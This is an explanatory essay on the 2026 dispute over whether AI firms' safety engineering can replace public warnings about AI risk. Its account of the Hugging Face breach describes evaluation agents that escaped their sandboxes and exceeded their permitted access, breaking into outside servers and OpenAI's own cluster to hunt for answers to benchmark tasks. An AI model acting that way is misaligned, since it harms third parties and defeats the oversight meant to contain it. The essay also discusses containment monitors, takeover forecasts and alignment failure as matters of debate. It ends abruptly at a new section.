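# Whether safety engineering by AI firms can replace public warnings about AI risk

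## How the dispute arose, and the terms it needs

In 2026, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence argued about how their industry should discuss the dangers of AI. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted AI firms to stop frightening the public and to put more of their engineers and computing power into testing what they build. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI firm Anthropic, and more than a thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disagreed. They thought AI might advance faster than anyone could make it safe, and that governments should prepare ways to slow it down.

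The narrower question underlying the dispute is whether safety engineering by AI firms can replace public warnings. Safety engineering is the work a firm does to make its systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing them, isolating them during tests, correcting their behaviour and monitoring them in use.

### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a program that a firm produces by training. During training, software repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the program's output fits the data and goals the firm has chosen. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so even its makers have to test the finished model to learn what it can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, and it may be well behind the frontier a year later.

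An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a computer for running code. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to fix a faulty program can read the files, change them, run the program, and try something else if it still fails. Firms often run many agents at once and sometimes let them divide up the work.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, in conditions that the tester has chosen. One evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and use a weakness in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had not been solved by any of the firm's models before July 2026. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and to decide which safeguards they need before release. It leaves some of the usual safeguards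 off during these tests, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly however skilled it is.

That makes some evaluations themselves risky. Firms run them in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what code an agent can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. Containment means keeping the system being tested from acting outside the sandbox.

Verification is narrower than evaluation. It means checking, by testing, simulation or proof, that a system meets a stated specification. If a lift is rated for eight people, an inspector can verify it by loading it with the weight of eight people and checking that the brakes hold. An engineer who keeps adding weight to see when the brakes slip is evaluating the lift, and doesn't need the rating to do so. Formal verification, the strictest form, is a mathematical proof, usually computer-checked, that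 a system meets its written specification.

Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, by means they accept. The definition includes the means because an agent can work single-mindedly on the task its developers set and still do things they would never have allowed.

### Three kinds of public warning

A public warning is a statement, made to people outside a firm, that AI may cause serious harm. An engineer's memo to a manager does not count, however alarming it is. The definition covers forecasts, disclosures and calls for policy, and better engineering may affect one of these a lot and another very little.

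A forecast is a claim about what AI may do in the future, sometimes with a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 percent. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that Hinton called such estimates a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate them. Nobody can check such a forecast when it is made, and it is hard to judge even afterwards, because a 10 percent chance of collapse is compatible with either outcome.

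A disclosure reports an existing hazard or an incident that has already occurred. In July 2026 the company Hugging Face told its users that an intruder had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that they replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts, and review recent activity. Investigators can check a disclosure against logs and other records, and the people at risk can act on it the same day.

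A call for policy is a request that governments, or an industry as a whole, do something about a danger. In the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Such a request may be wise or foolish, but it is not true or false in the way that a disclosure is. It is usually based on a forecast, a disclosure or both.

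A single document can combine disclosure, forecasts and calls for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet, which is a forecast. He then proposes a plan for firms and governments, which is a call for policy. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is mostly disclosure, but it also includes a forecast that many other developers' models will soon be about as capable.

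### Substitutes and complements

Brakes and road signs both prevent crashes. Brakes substitute for signs if better brakes reduce the need for signs. The two are complements if improving either one makes the other more useful.

Both relations can hold on the same road. Suppose a sign at the top of a steep hill tells truck drivers to use a low gear because their brakes might overheat. Once every truck has brakes that cannot overheat, the highway authority can take the sign down. Another sign, at the bottom of the hill, warns that the bridge ahead is closed. Good brakes make this sign more valuable, since a driver who reads it late can still stop in time, but they do not replace it, because without the sign the driver would not know that the bridge is closed.

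Safety engineering may or may not be able to replace public warnings, and the answer may differ depending on whether the warning is a forecast, a disclosure or a call for policy.

### The events of 2026

AI firms had been issuing warnings since before the summer. On 26 January Amodei published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), described a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. Huang's tone was still fairly mild in March, when someone at an Nvidia conference asked him how Anthropic could have better handled its messy contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He praised the wish to warn people about the technology and added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

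The breach began in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The firm gave the agents in many of these training runs no access to the internet or to one another, but they found ways to get both. A team inside the firm noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what it meant, and the firm resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs.

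By 8 July agents working on ExploitGym were in contact with one another again, and they soon regained access to the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They rarely gave up, and instead looked for the answers elsewhere. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and over the next few days they broke in, though no person had directed them to.

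The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others got into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The agents did not improve their scores, and the harm was small by the standards of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Amodei, who treats the episode as one of his two main reasons for alarm, grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

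Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools, and the company made it public on 16 July, before OpenAI had recognised its own agents' part in it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July the firm announced that its models were responsible and called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). It published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a separate investigation. By then OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

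Huang's best-known remarks of the summer came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, when Axios (2026) published an hour-long interview with him. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy. He also said that the public had already got the message about how powerful AI is. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) paraphrased this as saying that the warnings had done their job and it was time for a different conversation.

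The employees' letter followed on 28 July and had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). By 2 August the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who also lists some of the prominent names, was reporting 1,324, which is why later accounts speak of more than 1,300. Senior figures signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. He added that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

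On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives his reasons as unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. He also wrote that those building AI sincerely believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The press covered his posts at once. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, considered the coverage hysterical and pointed out that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, responded the same week that fears of this kind served to bring in cybersecurity business (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

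Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared that weekend, 12–13 September. In it he called for AI firms to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026), who is sceptical about letting the industry police itself, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably.

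Huang answered in two long interviews. CBS News released an excerpt from the first on 18 September and broadcast the full interview on Sunday 20 September. He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and said that the industry should go as fast as it can. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with an earlier appearance at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, where President Trump telephoned him on stage to call AI fears a hoax. Huang did not adopt the word, and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt that it was out of control. On CBS he was harsher about the people giving the warnings. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him calling them "irresponsible" and saying that they were spreading "doomsday narratives".

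The second interview, with the journalist Ezra Klein for a *New York Times* podcast, came out on 23 September. Much of it concerned the Hugging Face breach. Huang treated the breach as two engineering problems, containment and alignment, and said that AI firms should move much of their effort from capability to verification. When Klein raised the employees' letter, Huang rejected its premise that competition prevents any single firm from slowing down, but he supported outside safety auditors (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

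In October the argument turned increasingly to motives, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defended the firms' leaders against the charge that their warnings were a scheme to enrich themselves. On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect, and named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. The announcement gives no reason. Huang was still running the company when he made all of the remarks above. The same month, Amodei published a sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

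## The case for safety engineering in place of alarm

Huang made his case mostly in interviews, so its parts came out in whatever order the questions happened to prompt them. The fullest version is the one he gave Klein on 23 September. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI agent is software that pursues an objective. When it does something its makers did not want, they have either failed to isolate it or failed to specify what it may and may not do.
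2. Engineers can find the causes of such failures, fix them, and change their procedures so that the same thing does not happen again.
3. A firm that cannot yet control a product can decline to release it, and a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should close.
4. The law already holds firms responsible for the damage they do, which gives them a strong reason to hold back.
5. Most AI firms spend the bulk of their effort on capability, and they should move the bulk of it to verification.
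6. Numerical forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific basis, so they give the public nothing to act on.
7. Frightening people does harm of its own.

Huang concluded that AI firms should get on with the engineering and stop alarming everyone. He stated nearly all of this argument outright, but he did not explain why a forecast without a scientific basis is useless to the people who hear it. The explanation added here, that such a forecast gives them nothing to act on, is the most natural one.

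### Loss of control as a fault to repair

When Klein brought up the Hugging Face breach, Huang began by describing agents in undramatic terms, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a long Chinese account of the interview. He described an agent as software that makes plans to raise its score under an objective function, a formula that rates outcomes. He saw nothing mysterious in many agents working together, since engineers have dealt with cooperating programs for decades. He also disliked the word "relentless" because it suggests a will. He pointed out that programmers have long talked of spawning and killing processes without thinking the processes were people.

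He then named two faults. The first was in containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The second was in alignment, which Dina reports he described as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. An agent with an incomplete objective will tend to take the most direct route to it. The breach fits this description fairly well, because the agents were working on tasks they could not solve and OpenAI had failed to put stealing the answers off limits.

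Putting containment first lets developers start testing agents before they have solved alignment. If the sandbox holds, a badly aligned agent can do little damage during a test, and its developers can study what went wrong and try again.

On 28 September, five days after the interview, Nvidia released a product along these lines, the Open Agent Safety Platform (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*). One part, OpenShell, runs agents in isolated environments and restricts their access to files, tools, networks and credentials. The other, Sentry, monitors the agents from outside, on separate processors. Nvidia says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its software boundary. Sentry presumably runs on separate hardware so that escaping the software does not also give an agent access to the monitor.

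Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that the company's platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI firms had been using it early on for evaluations. He was judging his own company's product, and his claim can't be tested, but it gives a concrete example of what Huang meant by an engineering solution.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one, is a harder case for him. Many people who warn about AI fear that this loop will run too fast for anyone to supervise. Huang told Klein that computing has always worked this way, because software helps engineers design computers that then run better software, but he accepted that the loop is speeding up. 龙玥 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, reports a more technical answer that Huang gave at the All-In Summit earlier in September. He described self-improvement as a set of reasonable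 techniques, such as letting a model store useful skills, review its past attempts and learn from data that other models have generated. A company can do all of this in-house, he said, but however fast the loop runs, it must still evaluate the result before release and check for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do.

### Declining to ship

When Klein asked what a firm should do if it does not know how to align its models, Huang answered, "Don't ship the product." Klein replied that the agents behind the breach had not been products. OpenAI was still testing them in its laboratory when they did the damage.

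This is a good objection, and Huang answered it by saying that a laboratory in that position should find the root cause, work out a solution and improve its process. If it knows what the problem is and only has to solve it, he argued, it has an ordinary engineering problem. But if it says that there is no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) gives the passage at length. He also promised that Nvidia would close if it ever lost control of what it was doing.

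Taken at face value, this rule is harsher than anything in the employees' letter, which asks for the means to slow down. Huang was optimistic because he thought containment was possible, and he said what should follow if it was not.

The letter's signatories would answer that a firm that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but Huang did not accept this. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein. In his view, an AI firm can keep a product it knows is unsafe off the market, just as a carmaker can. He could not believe that the American public was pushing anyone to release untested products. He added that he had never before heard company heads say they could pace themselves only if the government exempted them from antitrust and product liability law.

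He thought existing law was enough, since firms that release unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. He wanted the authorities to use the powers they have: "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." At a G20 event earlier in September, he had argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. All this shows that firms are able to hold back, but not whether liability would outweigh competitive pressure.

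### The 80/20 figures

Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design. He estimated that most AI laboratories put 80% of theirs into capability. He said the balance would change, and that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

The reports differ on whether Huang was predicting the change or calling for it. In Dina's version, he expects the balance to flip. In 董静's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he says it needs to flip gradually. The difference matters because someone may have to press the firms to make the change if it isn't going to happen anyway.

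These changes are larger than they sound. If a firm that now divides its effort as Huang described reverses the ratio without spending more, its capability work falls to a quarter of the present level. If it increases evaluation tenfold and keeps to the new ratio, it needs two and a half times its present budget, and capability work still falls by more than a third.

| | Capability | Evaluation and verification | Total |
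|---|---|---|---|
| Today, on Huang's estimate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ratio reversed, same total | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Ratio reversed, ten times the evaluation | 50 | 200 | 250 |

This is only an illustration, since Huang applied the ratio to effort and the tenfold figure to computing power. But it suggests that a firm that took his advice soon, with a budget close to its present one, would slow its capability work considerably. Amodei asks for much the same outcome in his essay.

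Huang told Klein, in 董静's account, that an unsafe technology is not an advanced technology, and that safety, alignment and evaluation are themselves part of technical progress. On this view, a firm that spends more on them is advancing in the way that now matters, and Huang would probably not have said it was slowing down. He could therefore tell CBS that "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should" without feeling any contradiction.

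Huang also had a charitable explanation for the present ratio. For more than a decade, he reasoned, the difficulty was to make AI useful at all, so it made sense to spend nearly everything on capability. Now that large numbers of people use the products, new problems are turning up, and the firms have to change from research laboratories into product engineering companies. Huang thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had excellent engineers, and on this view the breach was a problem that came with the transition. His comparison assumes an answer to a technical question, which is whether AI models are enough like chips for Nvidia's ratio to be a sensible target.

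### Do warnings do no good, or have they done their work?

Someone could accept everything so far and still want the warnings to continue, because a firm can both test its models thoroughly and tell the public about the dangers. To argue that engineering should replace the warnings, Huang needed a claim about the warnings themselves, and he made two different ones at different times.

The strong version of this case is that warnings do no good. Huang said roughly this to Klein when they discussed Hinton's estimate of 10 percent, which he called "not grounded on science". He added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner also quotes him telling alarmists not to imagine that they are doing "a social good". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that elsewhere in the interview he called fears about AI's threat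 to human existence a "distraction". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about the risks to humanity at about the same time.

Huang cited the forecasters' record as evidence, calling it "literally horrible". Hinton once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still in demand. At the All-In Summit, Huang gave a longer list, which 龙玥 reproduces. It included predictions that AI would soon write 90 percent of all code and that half of entry-level jobs would vanish within months, and claims that the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release.

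Most of these predictions are about jobs. Their failure is a reason to be wary of confident people, but it is little evidence of whether agents will escape control. One of them is also a weaker example than he made it sound. At the summit he counted the forecast about code as simply wrong, but when he returned to it with Klein, he disputed only the inference that the world would no longer need software engineers.

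His own figure of zero does not help him here either. Dina distinguishes the claim that apocalyptic predictions lack a scientific grounding, which is about evidence, from the claim that the chance is 0%, which is about probability. If nobody has the evidence to support 10%, it is hard to see who has the evidence to support 0%. His argument would be stronger if he dropped the zero and claimed only that the forecasters don't know.

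The strong thesis also includes the claim that alarm does damage, and Huang gave several examples over the year:

- Young people may decide that college is pointless if they think AI will take the jobs they would train for.
- Workers and companies may avoid using AI, which he told Axios was a greater danger than the ones in the warnings.
- Critical occupations may run short of workers. Ma (2026) reports this from an interview that Huang gave in the spring, in which he granted that the people giving the warnings were trying to help.
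- Investors may keep their money out of AI safety. On a podcast in January, he complained that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026).

The claim about investment matters most to whether safety engineering can replace warnings. If it is true, warnings reduce the money and goodwill available for that engineering, and people who care about safety have a reason to keep quiet. Huang offered it as a plausible mechanism, but it needs evidence about how people respond to warnings.

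The weaker thesis is that warnings were useful but have served their purpose and should now give way to engineering. It comes from The News International's paraphrase of the July interview. Axios' own write-up has no such remark, so the exact wording may not be reliable. But the thesis fits the distinction he drew in March between warning people and scaring them, as reported by Bloomberg Government.

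This weaker thesis is easier to defend. Its defenders can accept that Hinton and others were right to speak up when few people were listening. They need only show that one more forecast would add little, now that governments, engineers and much of the public have heard the message. The thesis works best against repeated forecasts. It gives no reason to keep quiet about a new incident, because people cannot already have heard about a newly discovered hazard.

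Even the strong thesis is hard to extend to silence about past accidents. 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026) reports that Huang wanted the industry to review actual accidents, find their root causes and build the lessons into its procedures. An industry can only do that if firms tell at least one another what went wrong. Huang objected mainly to forecasts, and then to the calls for policy based on them.

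### Normal technology and ordinary oversight

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor defend a related view on broader grounds in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan discussed the essay with Klein on 9 October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. According to the episode's introduction, their position is that AI is close enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that society already has a road map for dealing with it.

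Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of a new capability from its spread through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades because organisations have to rebuild their work around the capability and move carefully where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little in the world until people give it access and authority, which they can withhold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be time to find problems and correct them.

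They recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with unforeseen harms. They contrast this with attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed when the controls failed. Much of the protection would come from outside the AI firms. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whoever wrote them.

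Huang made a similar point about cybersecurity when he told Klein that the world needs open models, which anyone can download and adapt, so that people can protect themselves. But resilience requires more of outsiders than his main argument does. An email provider or a hospital has to know how AI systems are failing before it can prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor such failures. Their position is a strong alternative to forecasts of doom, but it gives a rather weak reason to stop disclosing incidents.

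SE Gyges's *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026) makes a simpler case for general readers. People supply the electricity, hardware and constant maintenance that an AI system needs, so they can turn it off. The systems called rogue in headlines are ones that nobody was watching. Gyges argues that the remedy is to require somebody to watch them, as we do with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, which "basically work" under supervision. Gyges adds that training models to follow instructions has proved easier than people expected, and that the agents that broke into important systems had been told to hack and hacked the wrong target.

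Gyges thinks that most AI firms now supervise their systems, even though no law requires it, because one big incident in July scared them, and that this is why there hasn't been another. A few months without one are weak evidence for this, and Hong reported in October that multiple accounts had featured rogue agents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Still, if Gyges is right, fear of getting into trouble made the firms more careful, partly because everyone had heard about the breach. This argument for ordinary oversight therefore depends partly on disclosure.

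The comparison with airlines and power plants also supports a different approach from Huang's. Those industries have inspectors, licences and mandatory reporting rules, and much of this regulation was written with hypothetical accidents in mind. Huang would rely mainly on general laws that apply once a firm has done damage or behaved irresponsibly.

### Common ground

Huang agreed with his opponents more than the tone of the dispute suggests. He called safety "paramount". He supported the employees' letter on third-party safety auditors and compared such auditors to the independent ones who check companies' accounts. According to 龙玥, he thought the safety part of Amodei's essay deserved to be taken seriously but objected to its forecasts. 冷眸 reports that he wanted the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI in either country could hurt everyone.

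Huang's support for auditors could commit him to accepting some public warnings. Financial auditors check a company's accounts so that outsiders can rely on them, and when a listed company's accounts are badly wrong, investors can read the auditor's opinion. If AI auditors worked the same way, a bad report would be a public warning of the disclosure kind. Huang could avoid this only by having the auditors report privately to the firms, which would make them quite unlike financial auditors.

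Huang and the letter's signatories still disagree about who should decide when a firm must hold back, and what everyone else should be told in the meantime. Huang left the decision to each firm, monitored by an auditor and under threat of liability. The signatories wanted governments to help create a way for all the firms to slow down together.

### What has to be true

Huang's argument depends on a number of factual claims. Some of them are about AI systems:

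- Firms can contain models more capable than today's, and will notice quickly when containment fails.
- Developers can specify what an agent must not do, and can test for it well enough that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use.
- AI models are sufficiently like chips that a large shift of effort into verification would make them much more reliable.
- Verification can keep up with capability, including when AI is speeding up the research.

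Others are about the firms and the law:

- A firm's leaders would recognise that they were losing control.
- They would then hold back a profitable product, or close a laboratory, while their competitors carried on.
- Existing law covers the harms in question, and the prospect of liability deters firms before the harm occurs.

The rest are about the people who hear the warnings:

- Forecasts of catastrophe contain no information that would help the public or governments prepare.
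- Warnings do more harm than good, on the strong thesis, or further warnings would add little to what people already know, on the weaker one.
- Nobody outside the firms needs to take precautions that they would take only if someone warned them.

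## The case for warning the public while the engineering is unfinished

People who favor public warnings do not oppose safety engineering. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its effort to studying and reducing the risks of AI, and he wants the whole industry to do more. In 2026 he came to think that risk prevention would fall behind unless firms also slowed the growth of their models' capabilities. If he is right, powerful systems will exist for a time without reliable means of controlling them. The case for public warnings is mostly about what people outside the firms need to know during that time.

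Those who make this case give four reasons: people outside the firms bear the risk and so have a claim to know about it, the firms cannot yet verify what they build, no firm can slow down alone, and some of the repairs depend on others. These reasons are often conflated, but they support different kinds of warning, and each could be true even if the others were false.

### People outside the firms bear the risk

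When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. This is a complaint about consent. A gambler needs permission to stake other people's money, and nearly everyone who would suffer if AI went badly wrong doesn't work at an AI firm. Amodei makes a milder version of this point when he writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. One benefit he expects from slower progress is more time for public deliberation, but people can't deliberate about a risk they haven't heard of.

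The case for warning the public holds even if the warning turns out to be wrong. Suppose a surgeon thinks a new operation might kill the patient, but too few people have had it for anyone to calculate the odds. The surgeon still has to tell the patient about the risk, and should also say how uncertain it is.

Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of societal collapse but called such estimates a "wild guess", conceding Huang's point that they have no scientific basis. His figure is worthless as a measurement, but it shows the public how worried one of the field's founders is. Even if Hinton is ten times too pessimistic, the chance of collapse is still at least 1 percent, and most people would want to know that.

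But a wild guess could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. If the true figure is one in a million, other problems deserve more of the public's attention. So Hinton's number can't support the case by itself, and people who hear it need to ask about his reasons.

Coxon's most quoted sentence, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, contains a forecast, but it is mainly a report of what a group of people believe, which a journalist can check by asking them. The employees' letter is a partial check. More than a thousand of them signed the statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Two current Anthropic employees also publicly agreed with Coxon's post. This is good evidence that serious worry is common inside the firms, but much weaker evidence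 that most of the staff think everyone might die by 2030, a claim that does not appear in the letter.

The public's claim to know about a risk also leaves open how firms should disclose it. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but a post on X is a poor place to explain how uncertain a forecast is. In his November essay, Amodei describes firms sharing detailed analyses of risk with the public so that society can oversee the firms better. Publishing such analyses regularly would meet the public's claim at least as well as an alarming post, provided that the firms stated plainly what their own leaders feared.

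### The firms cannot yet verify what they build

Amodei gives two reasons for thinking the engineering is running late. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The other is the Hugging Face breach.

The incident did little damage, but it alarmed him because he thinks the harm a group of agents can do depends on both how badly aligned and how capable they are. In July the agents were badly aligned, and he thinks their limited capability kept the harm small. Firms are now raising capability quickly, and unless alignment improves at least as quickly, a similar failure in a year could be far worse. This is why he worries about agents taking over the internet within six to twelve months, and he suggests that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

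He opposed slowing down in 2023, when others first proposed a pause, because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are finally worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

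Several of the people who do this work agree it is falling behind. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with development. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience evaluating what models can do, called the recent progress "a shock". Huang wanted the firms to expand the work of engineers like these, but they don't think expanding it will be enough at the present speed. The work is difficult partly because a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use.

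Warnings should reach the public as well as regulators and auditors, because people and organisations are already deciding whether to give agents access to their email, files and bank accounts. A hospital manager who knew that the makers of an agent could not vouch for it might keep it away from patient records. A plain disclosure of what the firm has tested, what it found and what it does not know would be much more useful to the manager than a forecast about the end of civilisation.

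The first step in Amodei's September plan is designed to produce information of this kind. Each frontier firm would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the firm was keeping its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with evaluators.

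Amodei is fairly optimistic about the outcome. He wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this outcome more than he argues for it. This matters because slowing down helps only if the engineers can solve the problem in the time they gain.

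Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives an AI system goals that its makers did not choose and cannot inspect. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people at nearly everything, would pursue those goals at humanity's expense and would have the means to succeed. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but in their view the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it, so nobody could use Huang's procedure of finding the root cause and improving the process. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an international ban on building superintelligence. If they are right about the facts, Huang's own rule would also support stopping this work, since he told Klein that laboratories with no way to contain their experiments should shut.

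The breach in July fits the beginning of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the agents pursued their task in ways nobody at OpenAI wanted, but it does not fit the end, because people found the agents, stopped them and studied what had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to much stronger ones. No incident so far can settle this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, takes their side, writing that there is no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence. People with this view see warning the public as the main thing anyone can do, rather than a stopgap until the engineers finish.

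### No firm can slow down alone

The letter's signatories describe a collective action problem, in which each party does better by acting alone, though all would do better if everyone held back. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. Anthropic had made a similar point about a pause by a single laboratory. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes in his commentary on Amodei's September essay, it said that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing.

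A public statement would help with this partly because the law limits what the heads of a few firms can agree in private. Amodei's second step is for firms in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and he notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their motives. Amodei's third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments, is beyond the power of any company.

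John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI firm Thinking Machines, gave another answer when he signed the letter, which he hoped would help to "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know this about them. Three firms might each be willing to slow down if they expected the others to do the same, but if each keeps its willingness private, all three will race. Private memos would not change that, but a letter signed by the chief scientists of rival firms might, because everyone can see who else has signed.

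The argument also relies on governments moving slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The hobbits have to rouse him while an army is already cutting down the forest. If a legislature needs years to act, people who wait for proof of danger will warn it too late. This is a good reason to start early, although it would apply equally if the danger turned out not to be real.

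Amodei's account of Anthropic complicates the claim that competition prevents firms from acting alone. He believes in a "race to the top", in which firms adopt good practices because their rivals have. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic also introduced embedded evaluators on its own. A firm can therefore take many safety measures by itself, including expensive ones. The signatories' narrower claim is that no firm can slow the frontier by itself, because another firm will be at the frontier the next month.

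This argument supports a warning that calls for policy, and by November Amodei had turned his into five principles for legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. If Huang is right that firms can hold back when they choose, there is much less need for such a call, but some outside check would still be needed to find out whether they were holding back.

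### Some repairs are in other people's hands

The first three arguments depend at least partly on contested views about the future of AI, but the fourth doesn't. A case from December 2026 illustrates it.

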